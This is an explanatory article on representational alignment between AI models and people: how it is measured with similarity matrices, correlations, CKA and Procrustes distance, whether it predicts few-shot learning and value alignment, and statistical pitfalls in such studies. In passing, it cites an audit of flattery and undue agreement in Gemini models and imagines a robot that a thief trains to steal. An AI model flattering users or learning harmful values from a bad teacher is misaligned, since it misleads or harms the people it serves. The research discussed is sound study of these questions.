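# Whether representational alignment predicts learning performance and value alignment

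## The question and its basic concepts

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a computer model, treat the same items as similar or different. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers all measure it, under several names. A model that judges similarity much as people do might learn new tasks from fewer examples and learn human values more easily. Researchers have proposed strong and weak versions of both ideas, and evidence for one version often does not support another.

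*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) illustrates the idea with a robot assistant that learns one person's values from that person's feedback on its actions. The robot steals candy and receives a penalty. The person does not want to repeat the lesson for every other kind of theft, and certainly does not want the robot to hurt somebody before it learns that hurting people is wrong. One penalty for a minor offence should steer the robot away from other acts that this person regards as similar. The robot also has to learn from a limited number of corrections, since few users would sit through hundreds or thousands.

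The robot is penalized for one act, stealing candy. The penalty it predicts for any other act depends on how similar it judges that act to be to stealing candy. Suppose the penalty is 10 points, and the robot multiplies it by each untried act's similarity to stealing candy, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person might rate pocketing a stranger's wallet at 0.8 and buying candy at 0.1. A robot with the same similarities would expect to lose 8 points for taking the wallet and 1 for buying candy. A robot that groups acts by the objects involved might reverse the two similarities. Given the same feedback and the same rule, it would then tend to avoid buying candy but be almost indifferent to taking the wallet.

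People also apply what they learn about one thing to similar things. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, proposed that the probability of carrying a learned response from one stimulus to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space", where similar things lie close together. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They told participants that the animal in one picture had a certain (fictitious) enzyme and asked how likely it was that the animal in another picture had it too. They then compared the answers with earlier similarity ratings of the same pictures. The correlation, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together on a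 scale from -1 to 1, was 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Noise probably explains some of the gap between these figures and 1, as each pair of pictures had only about nine ratings. But the vegetable figure is low enough to suggest that judging how similar two things look is partly a different task from judging what would be true of both.

Shepard's law covers one familiar item and one new one, but the robot will soon have many lessons to combine, some of them conflicting. Tenenbaum and Griffiths recast the law in a more general statistical form in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*.

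### Representations, references and few-shot learning

A representation is the internal pattern by which an agent encodes an input. In a neural network it is usually a vector, a list of numbers that the network computes from an image or a sentence, and researchers can read it directly. They have to infer a person's representations from behaviour, most commonly from similarity judgements, in which a participant rates how alike two pictures are, say from 0 to 10, or decides which of two items is more like a third. With enough of these judgements, researchers can reconstruct a vector for each item so that similar items are near each other. Both kinds of vector are usually called embeddings.

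The reference is the system with which researchers compare the agent, such as a group of people, a brain or another model. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, divides a typical comparison into the data, the two systems, the measurements taken from each, the embeddings inferred from those measurements, and a function that turns the embeddings into a single score. When the reference is a group of people, the score usually measures how close the agent is to an average over many raters, so an agent can score well and still differ from the particular person it serves. Wynn and colleagues, for instance, collected their human value ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and caution that these do not represent all perspectives.

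A learning agent is any system that changes its estimates or behaviour in response to examples or feedback. Few-shot learning means learning a new category or task from a handful of examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, gave image models between 1 and 80 labelled pictures per category. When there are only a few examples, they rule out few possibilities, so the agent has to rely on what it already assumes about which things belong together. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a 16th-century alchemist who watches a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both know the materials very well, but the alchemist has the wrong expectations about how they work and would learn poorly from the demonstration.

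The chemist's way of sorting substances helps because it matches how substances behave. Likewise, human-like representations should speed up learning only where the human sense of similarity fits the task, and Wynn and colleagues accept that non-human representations may be better for some tasks. They expect human-like representations to help with learning human values, since the judgements to be learned come from people.

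### Shared concepts and shared values

Value alignment is the degree to which an agent's choices or judgements agree with the human values it should follow. It is harder to define than representational alignment. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) object that the existing broad definitions don't specify whose values count or what a value would be for an AI. In practice, researchers mostly judge value alignment by what a system does. Muttenthaler and colleagues consider this insufficient, because a system that behaves well in a narrow test may not do so elsewhere.

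The candy robot shows that an agent can have perfect representational alignment with its user without value alignment. Wynn and colleagues build their agents from two separate parts, a fixed table of similarities between acts and a reward that comes from outside. If the robot has an exact copy of its user's similarities but a thief rewards it for stealing candy, it infers that wallets are worth taking too, just as fast as the honest robot reached the opposite conclusion.

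Differences in concepts can also lead an observer to misjudge a person's preferences. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a small bakery to a fast-food chain. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can be reached only through an unlocked building. Alice does not realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the chain. An observer who assumes that she knows every route will conclude that she prefers the chain, and an assistant built on that conclusion will keep bringing her coffee from the chain.

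Rane and colleagues simulated this story with three small maze maps. In the hardest case, the simulated walker could reach its preferred goal on only one map. A program that inferred only the walker's preferences picked the wrong goal with high confidence. A second program, which also inferred what the walker understood about the maze, picked the right one. The judgements of 100 human participants were much closer to the second program's.

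The paper's title calls concept alignment a prerequisite, but the simulation supports a slightly different claim, that the program needed a model of the other party's concepts. The successful program represented the maze differently from the walker. It included the hidden passages and allowed for the possibility that the walker did not know about them. An agent could have such a model of another's concepts while its own representations were organised quite differently.

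### What "predicts" can mean

Sucholutsky and Griffiths title one of their results "Alignment predicts few-shot learning performance". "Predicts" can mean at least three things here, and they require different evidence.

The most modest is a correlation across agents. Researchers compute an alignment score and a performance score for each of a set of existing models, then check whether the two scores are related. Sucholutsky and Griffiths's result is of this kind and covers 491 image models. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) contains a similar comparison for language models: those that did well on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, generally had higher alignment with people. There were notable exceptions, especially among base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions. Some of these were less human-like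 than their benchmark scores would suggest.

A forecast requires more than a pattern in existing data. The score must be computed before the outcome is known, for an agent or a training run that was not used to establish the pattern, and the outcome must then match. A pattern across 491 models from one software library may not hold for a model built differently next year. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attempt something close to a forecast for language models. They study the same problem as in the candy lesson, since training a model to follow one value also shifts its adherence to other values. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of two values were, and these similarities correlated at 0.45 with the shifts that training later produced. Because they compared values within a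 model, with no human reference, the result is evidence about whether similarity governs how a lesson spreads, but it provides little evidence about whether being similar to people helps.

The strongest claim is that raising an agent's alignment score would cause its performance to improve. Neither a correlation nor a successful forecast establishes this, because a third factor may affect both alignment and performance. For example, larger and more varied training data could make a model both more human-like and a better learner, and raising its alignment score some other way might then not improve its performance. Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjusted their correlations for each model's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-classification test on which all the models had trained, but this accounts for only one such factor. A direct test has to change the representations while holding other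 things fixed, as Wynn and colleagues do in simulation when they scramble an agent's similarity table by varying amounts.

The distinction matters when developers use alignment with people to choose architectures and training data or to tune a model's settings, as Wynn and colleagues suggest they could. To pick the best of several finished models, a developer only needs alignment to be a reliable predictor, whatever the reason, but a developer who tunes a model to raise its alignment score is relying on the causal claim.

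A claim that representational alignment is necessary or sufficient for an outcome allows no exceptions. If it were necessary, no agent could reach the outcome without it, so a single agent that did would refute the claim. If it were sufficient, every highly aligned agent would reach the outcome, so a single failure would refute the claim. A correlation can hold despite many exceptions of both kinds.

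Researchers in this field use "necessary" and "sufficient" loosely, and not always consistently. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call human alignment "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for using limited data efficiently, although a condition that is only often enough is not strictly sufficient. They say it is not necessary because very poorly aligned models also learned new categories better than moderately aligned ones. Their short overview, *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, describes representational alignment as a prerequisite for value alignment. Yet the survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which both of them co-wrote, holds that it is neither a prerequisite for aligned outputs nor a guarantee of them. The survey compares this to two sorting algorithms that take quite different steps and return the same list. Wynn and colleagues call representational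 alignment helpful but not sufficient.

The thief's robot shows that representational alignment is not sufficient for value alignment. Whether it is necessary depends on how much teaching the agent receives. A robot given a verdict on every act it could ever perform could behave exactly as its user wished without any sense of similarity, because it could look up each verdict. The claim that representational alignment is a prerequisite becomes plausible when verdicts are scarce and the agent keeps encountering unfamiliar acts. Even then, it is mainly a claim about how fast the agent learns and how much harm it does while learning.

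### Where the question comes from

The method of comparison is much older than the interest in AI. In 1962 Shepard introduced a form of multidimensional scaling, which uses pairwise similarities to arrange items as points in space so that similar ones lie close together. This gave psychologists a way to study mental representations that they could not observe. It was also laborious, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 100 items require something like 10,000 judgements. Later work depends on a step that Shepard and Chipman took in 1970. They compared two sets of relations among the same objects, without having to match individual mental states with individual things.

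Neuroscientists had a similar problem. Electrode recordings from a monkey's brain and scans of a human brain use different units, and no one can say which human measurement corresponds to which monkey neuron. Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues published in 2008, avoids this problem by computing a table for each brain of how much its responses to each pair of stimuli differ, then correlating the tables. In one of its first applications, they showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys and people and found matching structure in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Ten years later, Peterson and colleagues found significant correlations between human similarity judgements and the internal activity of image-recognition networks.

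Most of this research used alignment to understand minds, brains and networks, or tried to increase alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths observed in 2023 that few studies had examined what a model gains from being aligned with people. Many researchers had assumed that closer alignment meant better performance, even though some models with low alignment scores classified images very well. In the same year, Wynn and colleagues studied the corresponding question for values, using agents that learn from human moral judgements.

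## Measuring how similar an agent's representations are to a reference

Most studies measure representational alignment with some version of representational similarity analysis. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini designed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models.

### From items to a single score

The researcher presents the same set of items, such as pictures, sounds, sentences or actions, to the agent and the reference. The comparison requires a similarity from each system for every pair of items, and N items form N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

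For a neural network, researchers usually record one layer's activations for each item as a vector, then calculate the similarity or distance between each pair of vectors. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists several options, including the straight-line (Euclidean) distance and 1 minus the correlation between the two vectors. Researchers use the same method for brain scans, where each vector has one number for each small volume of tissue.

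A researcher can also ask a language model to rate similarity directly. Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe a prompt that gives the web codes of two colours and requests a similarity from 0 to 1. In their illustration, the answer for a red and a purple is 0.3. Such a rating is an output and may not match the similarity of the model's internal activations, so a study that uses ratings and one that uses activations may reach different conclusions about the same model.

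Asking people to rate every pair of objects soon becomes impractical as the number of objects grows. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* covers 1,854 objects, which form about 1.7 million pairs. It instead uses trials in which people pick the odd one out of three objects, which implies that the other two are the most alike. The similarity of two objects is the probability that people would pick the third as the odd one out, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. There are about a billion such triplets, too many to ask about, so the researchers estimated the probabilities with a model that describes each object by 66 numbers. Part of this human reference is therefore a prediction of what people would choose.

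The researcher then arranges each system's answers in a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per item. The diagonal compares each item with itself, and the entries below it repeat those above, so the researcher lists only the entries above the diagonal, in the same order for both systems. The correlation between the two lists is the alignment score. Many researchers use dissimilarities instead, which makes no difference as long as they do so for both systems.

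Suppose the candy robot and its user each judge the similarity of four actions: stealing candy, taking a wallet, buying candy and returning a lost wallet. These actions form six pairs.

| Pair of actions | Person's similarity | Person's rank | Robot's similarity | Robot's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing candy, taking a wallet | 0.80 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Buying candy, returning a wallet | 0.60 | 2 | 0.90 | 2 |
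| Taking a wallet, returning a wallet | 0.20 | 3 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Stealing candy, buying candy | 0.10 | 4 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Taking a wallet, buying candy | 0.05 | 5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Stealing candy, returning a wallet | 0.00 | 6 | 0.75 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation depends only on the ranks. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs. The ranks differ by 1 in four of the six rows and match in the other two, so Σd² is 4 and the score is 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.886.

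### Correlations and triplets

The Pearson correlation uses the similarities themselves. It stays the same if the robot adds a constant to all its ratings or multiplies them all by a positive number, so it doesn't matter that the robot's ratings are much higher than the person's. It does depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between ratings. The robot's 0.20 is far below its other ratings, whereas the person's four lowest ratings are close together, and the Pearson correlation is only 0.57. If the robot rated that pair at 0.70 instead, its ranking and the Spearman correlation would stay the same, but the Pearson correlation would rise to 0.88.

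Nili and colleagues generally recommend rank correlations, because distances in a model and distances in a brain scan need not be linearly related. A similar argument applies to human ratings, since a step from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale may not mean the same as a step from 8 to 9. However, a rank correlation gives large and trivial gaps between distances the same weight. As a compromise, Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, sets all distances below one threshold to zero and all distances above another to the maximum. Differences among very small distances, or among very large ones, indicate little about how easily one could tell the items apart.

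Kendall's tau checks whether both systems put every two entries of the matrix in the same order. The version called tau-a is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. The six pairs of actions allow 15 comparisons. The robot and the person agree on 13 and disagree on 2, so tau-a is 11/15, or 0.73.

Tau-a works better than the other correlations when an agent makes only crude distinctions. A second robot might give 1 to any two thefts or any two honest acts and 0 to everything else. Its Pearson correlation with the person would be 0.96, well above the first robot's 0.57, even though it rates all four mixed pairs the same. Its Spearman correlation would be 0.83, close to the first robot's. Its tau-a would be only 0.53, because tau-a gives no credit for ties. Nili and colleagues found the same problem in simulated brain data for which they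 knew the true model. Two models that contained only categories scored significantly higher than the true model with the Spearman correlation, but the true model scored highest with tau-a. For this reason, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* uses tau-a to compare vision models with brain recordings.

Triplet agreement is the share of questions of the form "is A closer to B or to C?" that two systems answer alike. Guessing would give about 50%. Four actions allow 12 such questions, and the first robot agrees with the person on all 12, even though its Spearman correlation is below 1. This is because each question compares two pairs that share an action, while the robot's two disagreements involve pairs that don't, such as whether the two acts with a wallet are more alike than the two acts with candy. Triplet agreement therefore leaves out some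 comparisons that a correlation includes, but people can answer the questions directly, without a rating scale.

### Measures that start from vectors

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of vectors that need not have the same length. For each unit in the network, the researcher subtracts its average activation over all items. The next step is a table K of dot products for one system, where the dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and an equivalent table L for the other. A kernel is a similarity function, in this case the dot product. The score is

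CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all entries. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating all the vectors together, moving them all by the same amount or doubling them all leaves the score as it was. Stretching a single direction changes it.

Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating or reflecting one set of points so that it lies as close as possible to the other. It is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. It depends on the overall size and position of the points unless the researcher removes these beforehand. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) removes both, so its version of the distance runs from 0 to 2.

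CKA is less sensitive than Procrustes distance to the smaller directions of variation. Suppose that the items in one network spread out by 10 along one axis and by 3 along another, and that a second network is identical except that it has lost the smaller axis. CKA falls only from 1 to 0.996, while Procrustes distance, on the normalised scale, rises from 0 to 0.084, about 4% of its range. CKA multiplies spreads that are already squared, so the largest direction dominates the score.

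Measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) find weighted combinations of units in one network that correlate as highly as possible with combinations in the other. In their basic form, these measures give the same score even if the axes are stretched by arbitrary amounts. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of these measures, reports the objection that this invariance can lead the measure to rate almost any two representations as equivalent when a layer has more units than there are items.

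The appropriate measure depends on which differences between representations should affect the score. The order of the units in a layer is usually arbitrary, so few researchers would want a score to depend on it. It is less clear whether a measure should ignore rotation. In some word embeddings each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from dark to bright, and a measure that ignores rotation discards that meaning. The function used to compute the similarity matrix also affects whether rotation changes the score. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances between items but generally changes correlations between activation vectors, because correlation subtracts each vector's mean activity, which depends on the choice of axes.

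Some measures also have a chance level above 0. For two sets of pure noise with d units each and n items, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), so with 1,000 items it is about 0.09 for 100 units and 0.5 for 1,000 units. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that wider networks can appear more similar for this reason alone. The problem is most likely to affect studies that compare small and large models by raw CKA, and calibrating each score against a null baseline removes it. Measures that count shared nearest neighbours also have a chance level, but it depends on the number of neighbours and items. If each of 100 items has 10 neighbours, about a tenth of those neighbours will match by chance.

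### Testing whether two matrices are related

The entries of a similarity matrix are not independent. With twenty items, the matrix has 190 entries above the diagonal, and each item appears in 19 of them. If the candy robot misunderstands what buying candy is, three of its six similarities will be wrong together. The usual significance test for a correlation assumes that the entries are independent, so it tends to make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

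A permutation test avoids this by shuffling items rather than individual entries. The researcher randomly reassigns the item labels in the agent's matrix, moving each row together with its column, and recalculates the correlation with the unchanged reference matrix. Each shuffle preserves the internal structure of the agent's matrix and removes only its correspondence with the reference. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the original one.

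Four actions are few enough to calculate the p-value exactly. If the six similarities were independent, 12 of the 720 possible orderings would correlate with the person's at 0.886 or higher, for a p-value of 0.017. But there are only 24 ways to relabel four actions, and 4 of them reach 0.886, so the correct p-value is 0.17. One relabelling, which swaps the two thefts with each other and the two honest acts with each other, gives a perfect correlation. Nili and colleagues want at least 7 items for this test, and their software requires 20.

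A low p-value means only that the two matrices are related in some way for the people in the study. Nili and colleagues note that very many models would pass such a test. The test also cannot show that one agent is closer to people than another. To compare two agents, researchers use the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement to estimate how much the difference between the agents varies.

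Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, argue that both the people and the items should count as samples, since researchers want conclusions that hold for other people and other items. The true variance of a score comes from the choice of people, the choice of items and measurement noise. Resampling people and items together overestimates this variance because it counts the noise three times. Their correction adds the variance from resampling people alone to the variance from resampling items alone, doubles the sum, and subtracts the variance from resampling both, which leaves the noise counted once.

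### The noise ceiling and averaging over people

A score of 0.5 may be poor or excellent, depending on how much people agree with each other. The noise ceiling is the expected score of a perfect model of the group, given the available data. Nili and colleagues estimate a lower bound by correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. They estimate an upper bound by including the person in the average, because the average then contains part of that person's own noise.

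*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* calculates the lower bound in a typical way, using the brain activity of people who listened to 165 sounds. For each of ten random selections of 82 sounds, the researchers left out one participant at a time and correlated that participant's matrix with the average of the others' matrices. They then took the median of each participant's ten correlations and averaged these medians over participants.

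If the best agent falls short of the ceiling, it misses something about the group. If it reaches a ceiling of 0.4, finding any remaining faults requires better data. However, the calculation treats all disagreement between people as noise. Two raters may disagree about whether downloading a film resembles theft, and each may give the same answer a month later. Asking the same people twice would help separate lasting differences of opinion from carelessness, which matters when the ratings concern values.

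Averaging people's matrices before comparing them with an agent's can greatly change the agent's score. Suppose each person's matrix consists of a shared pattern plus independent noise, and any two people's matrices correlate at 0.25. An agent whose matrix matches the shared pattern exactly will correlate at 0.5 with each person's. If the researcher averages 12 people's matrices first, most of the noise cancels and the same agent scores 0.89. Nili and colleagues correlate the agent's matrix with each person's and then average the correlations, so their scores are not comparable with those from studies that average the matrices first.

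### Choosing the layer and the items

A network has many layers, each with its own similarity matrix, so "the alignment of the model" usually means the alignment of one layer. With language models, researchers must also choose between the vector of the last word and an average over the whole text. Trying every layer and reporting the highest score tends to overstate alignment. If all 12 layers of a network truly have an alignment of 0.30, and each measured score has an independent error of about 0.10, the highest score will be around 0.46 on average. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of people and items and scoring it on another removes the bias, and Schütt and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-validation for any model with adjustable parts.

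The choice of items matters at least as much. The second robot, which can only tell thefts from honest acts, scores well on the four actions because the largest differences among them are between thefts and honest acts. If the researcher tested it on thefts alone, it would give every pair the same similarity, leaving no ranking to correlate. Similarly, a model that can tell animals from objects and little else can score well on a set of photographs of animals and household objects. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that when networks' outputs agree closely, the inputs may just have been easy, and unusual ones could reveal large differences.

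### How researchers test the measures themselves

Ding and colleagues began with two requirements. A measure should register little difference between networks that differ only in their random starting point (the seed), and a large difference when a representation loses information that the network needs. In their tests on BERT, a language model from 2018, a popular variant of CCA called projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) failed the first requirement. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

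CKA failed the second test. Ding and colleagues deleted directions of variation from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and measured how accurately a simple classifier could tell from the remaining activations whether a film review was positive. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a larger difference than a change of random seed produces. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance reached that threshold after about 85% of the directions were deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

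They then turned these requirements into a general test. From a collection of networks or layers, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task and measured how far each of the others was from it in accuracy and in representation. A good measure of representational distance should rank the others in the same order as the difference in accuracy does. For language models, the Spearman correlations between the two differences were as follows.

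| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed of the final training stage | Sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
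| Seeds of both training stages | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance never did much worse than the best measure, and Ding and colleagues consider it the most dependable of the three. The last two rows are more troubling because no measure detected much of the clear difference in how well the networks handled antonyms and numbers. For image networks tested on 19 kinds of corrupted pictures, the correlations for Procrustes distance and CKA were about 0.05. All of these measures can therefore almost entirely miss a difference in performance.

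A different test can reverse the ranking of the measures. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten image networks of the same design from different random seeds and checked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the corresponding layer. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, the match was correct 96% of the time with CKA, 19% with Procrustes distance, and 12.5% with PWCCA, the same as guessing among eight layers. For vision transformers, a newer design, even CKA was correct only 35% of the time.

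*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, covering 24 measures, six tests and 14 network designs for text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of the tests, similar to Ding and colleagues', check whether differences in representation go with differences in accuracy or in individual answers. Three others check whether a measure can distinguish networks that ought to differ, for example because some were trained on random labels. The last checks whether similarity between layers of a single network falls as the layers get further apart. No measure did consistently well. CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, which researchers had seldom used. It measures how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

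Even how the data was prepared made a large difference. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance, one that rescales all representations to the same overall size and one that does not. For BERT, the version without rescaling was much better at separating networks by how many random labels they had trained on, scoring 0.86 against 0.49 on a scale up to 1. For one graph network, the version with rescaling correlated better with differences in the networks' answers, at 0.63 against −0.18.

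The two performance tests could also give different results for the same measure. Among BERT models that differed only in their seed, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with how much two models' answers differed, but −0.06 with the difference in their accuracy. This can happen because two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. These figures are rather uncertain because each dataset had only ten models, and all 45 pairs came from those ten. Klabunde and colleagues also used only the last layer before the output. Like Ding and colleagues, they compared networks with one another rather than with a human reference, so their results do not show which measure of similarity to people best predicts how well an agent learns.

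## Testing whether alignment scores go with performance

Studies that link alignment to performance usually use two correlations. The first is between an agent's similarity matrix and the reference's, and it gives the agent's alignment score. The second is across agents, with one alignment score and one performance measure for each, and it shows whether agents with higher scores also perform better. Wynn and colleagues, for example, use a Spearman correlation to score each simulated agent, then plot the agents' rewards and immoral actions against those scores.

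Suppose that five candy robots learn from the same user's feedback.

| Robot | Alignment score | Rank | Average reward | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 1 | 6.1 | 2 |
| B | 0.70 | 2 | 6.8 | 1 |
| C | 0.55 | 3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| D | 0.30 | 4 | 4.4 | 3 |
| E | 0.10 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

In the Spearman formula, n is now the number of robots, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. To test this correlation, the researcher shuffles the rewards among the robots. Shuffling the items within one robot's matrix would only test whether that robot is aligned at all. Of the 120 possible orders of the rewards, 8 give a correlation of 0.80 or more, so p is 0.067.

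Either correlation can be high while the other is low. For example, five robots with alignment scores between 0.02 and 0.10 are all poorly aligned, but their rewards could still have a perfect positive correlation with those scores.

A correlation across agents is imprecise when there are few agents. If the true rank correlation is near zero, its standard error is about 1/√(n − 1). *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares evaluation methods on 15 language models, gives a standard error of 0.27 and cites advice to use at least ten models. Correlations that are significant only by chance are also larger in small samples. When Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated two unrelated quantities in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019), these chance correlations were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

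### Repeated runs are not new agents

Luck affects how an agent performs, so researchers often run each agent many times. They should still treat the agent as the unit of analysis, counting all its runs together as one independent observation.

With 20 agents and a correlation of 0.40, the usual test statistic is t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)) ≈ 1.85, which gives p ≈ 0.08. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.72. If the researcher runs each agent 100 times, enters all 2,000 results as separate observations, and still finds a correlation of 0.40, t rises to about 19.5 and p falls almost to zero, although the study has no new agents. All 100 runs of an agent share its alignment score and every other trait that might affect its performance.

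This mistake is common in other fields. In an example from Makin and Orban de Xivry, researchers measure ten people before and after a treatment. With ten observations, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant, but the threshold falls to 0.44 if the researchers count both measurements of each person. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives a more extreme example, with two rats measured ten times each. A test of whether the rats come from a population with a mean of 50 gives p = 0.00000027 if all 20 measurements count as independent, and p = 0.287 if each rat counts as one observation.

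The size of the error depends on how similar the repeated measurements are. If each unit has m measurements and any two from the same unit correlate at ρ, the effective sample size is the number of measurements divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, used 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, each given to several models under several conditions. Responses to the same prompt correlated at only 0.171, but this reduced the effective sample size to about 1,700, so the published confidence intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been.

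The simplest remedy is to average each agent's runs and correlate the 20 averages with the 20 alignment scores. The extra runs still help, because they make each average more accurate. A mixed-effects model keeps the individual runs:

performance of agent i in run j = a + b × alignmentᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here uᵢ is the same in all of an agent's runs, and eᵢⱼ varies from run to run. The model estimates how much agents differ for reasons other than alignment and includes that variation in the uncertainty in b. When all agents have the same number of runs, the result is essentially the same as when the researcher averages each agent's runs. The model is more useful when agents have unequal numbers of runs or face different tasks. If the researcher leaves out uᵢ, t is inflated again.

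Wynn and colleagues group agents by alignment score into bins 0.05 wide and plot the average outcome in each bin. This makes the shape of a relation easier to see, but a correlation between bin averages would be far higher than the correlation across agents, because averaging removes most of the differences between agents with similar scores. With ten agents per bin, a correlation of 0.40 could become about 0.8.

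Generating more agents in a simulation takes very little effort, so a researcher can make any nonzero correlation statistically significant by adding enough of them. The size of the correlation and the shape of the relationship are therefore more informative than the p-value.

### Models from the same family

Even separately trained models may not be independent, because developers release models in families with similar designs and training data. Combining two families can produce a correlation that exists in neither. For example, if alignment and performance are unrelated within each of two equally large families, but one family averages two within-family standard deviations higher on both, the correlation across all the models will be 0.5.

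*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tests whether language models that represent different languages in similar ways are better at applying what they learn in English to other languages. It covers 21 models from five families. The study compares languages inside each model, not models with humans, but the statistical problem is the same. One measure of similarity, ANC, averages how consistently individual neurons respond to the same sentence in two languages. Another, ILO, depends on how often the nearest neighbours of a word or word fragment come from other languages.

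| Measure | Spearman correlation with transfer | Adjusted for model size | Without the mainly English OPT family | p-value from shuffling within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

For the last column, Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores only among models of the same family, which preserves the differences between families. ILO passed this test but ANC did not, so ANC's correlation of 0.84 comes largely from differences between families. There are only five families, and the researchers put the effective sample size for these differences closer to five than to 21.

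A researcher can also resample whole families with replacement and recalculate the correlation each time. Five families allow only 126 different resamples, so the confidence interval is rough. A mixed-effects model can instead include a term for each family, as it does for each agent.

Models can also be related because they started from the same pretrained network. Ding and colleagues built 100 language models by giving each of ten pretrained networks ten different final training runs, and they warn that ordinary p-values are invalid for these models because of this shared origin.

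Some studies use pairs of models as observations. These pairs, like the entries of a similarity matrix, are not independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole models, along with all the pairs that contain them.

### Adjusting for a third factor

Suppose that larger models tend to be both more human-like and better at a task. The partial correlation is the correlation between alignment and performance that remains after removing the linear effect of size. The researcher fits one line that predicts alignment from size and another that predicts performance from size, then correlates the two sets of prediction errors. The result depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

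r(AP·S) = (r(AP) − r(AS) × r(PS)) / √((1 − r(AS)²)(1 − r(PS)²)),

where A is alignment, P is performance and S is size. If alignment and performance correlate at 0.5 and each correlates at 0.7 with size, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02. The same formula works with Spearman correlations.

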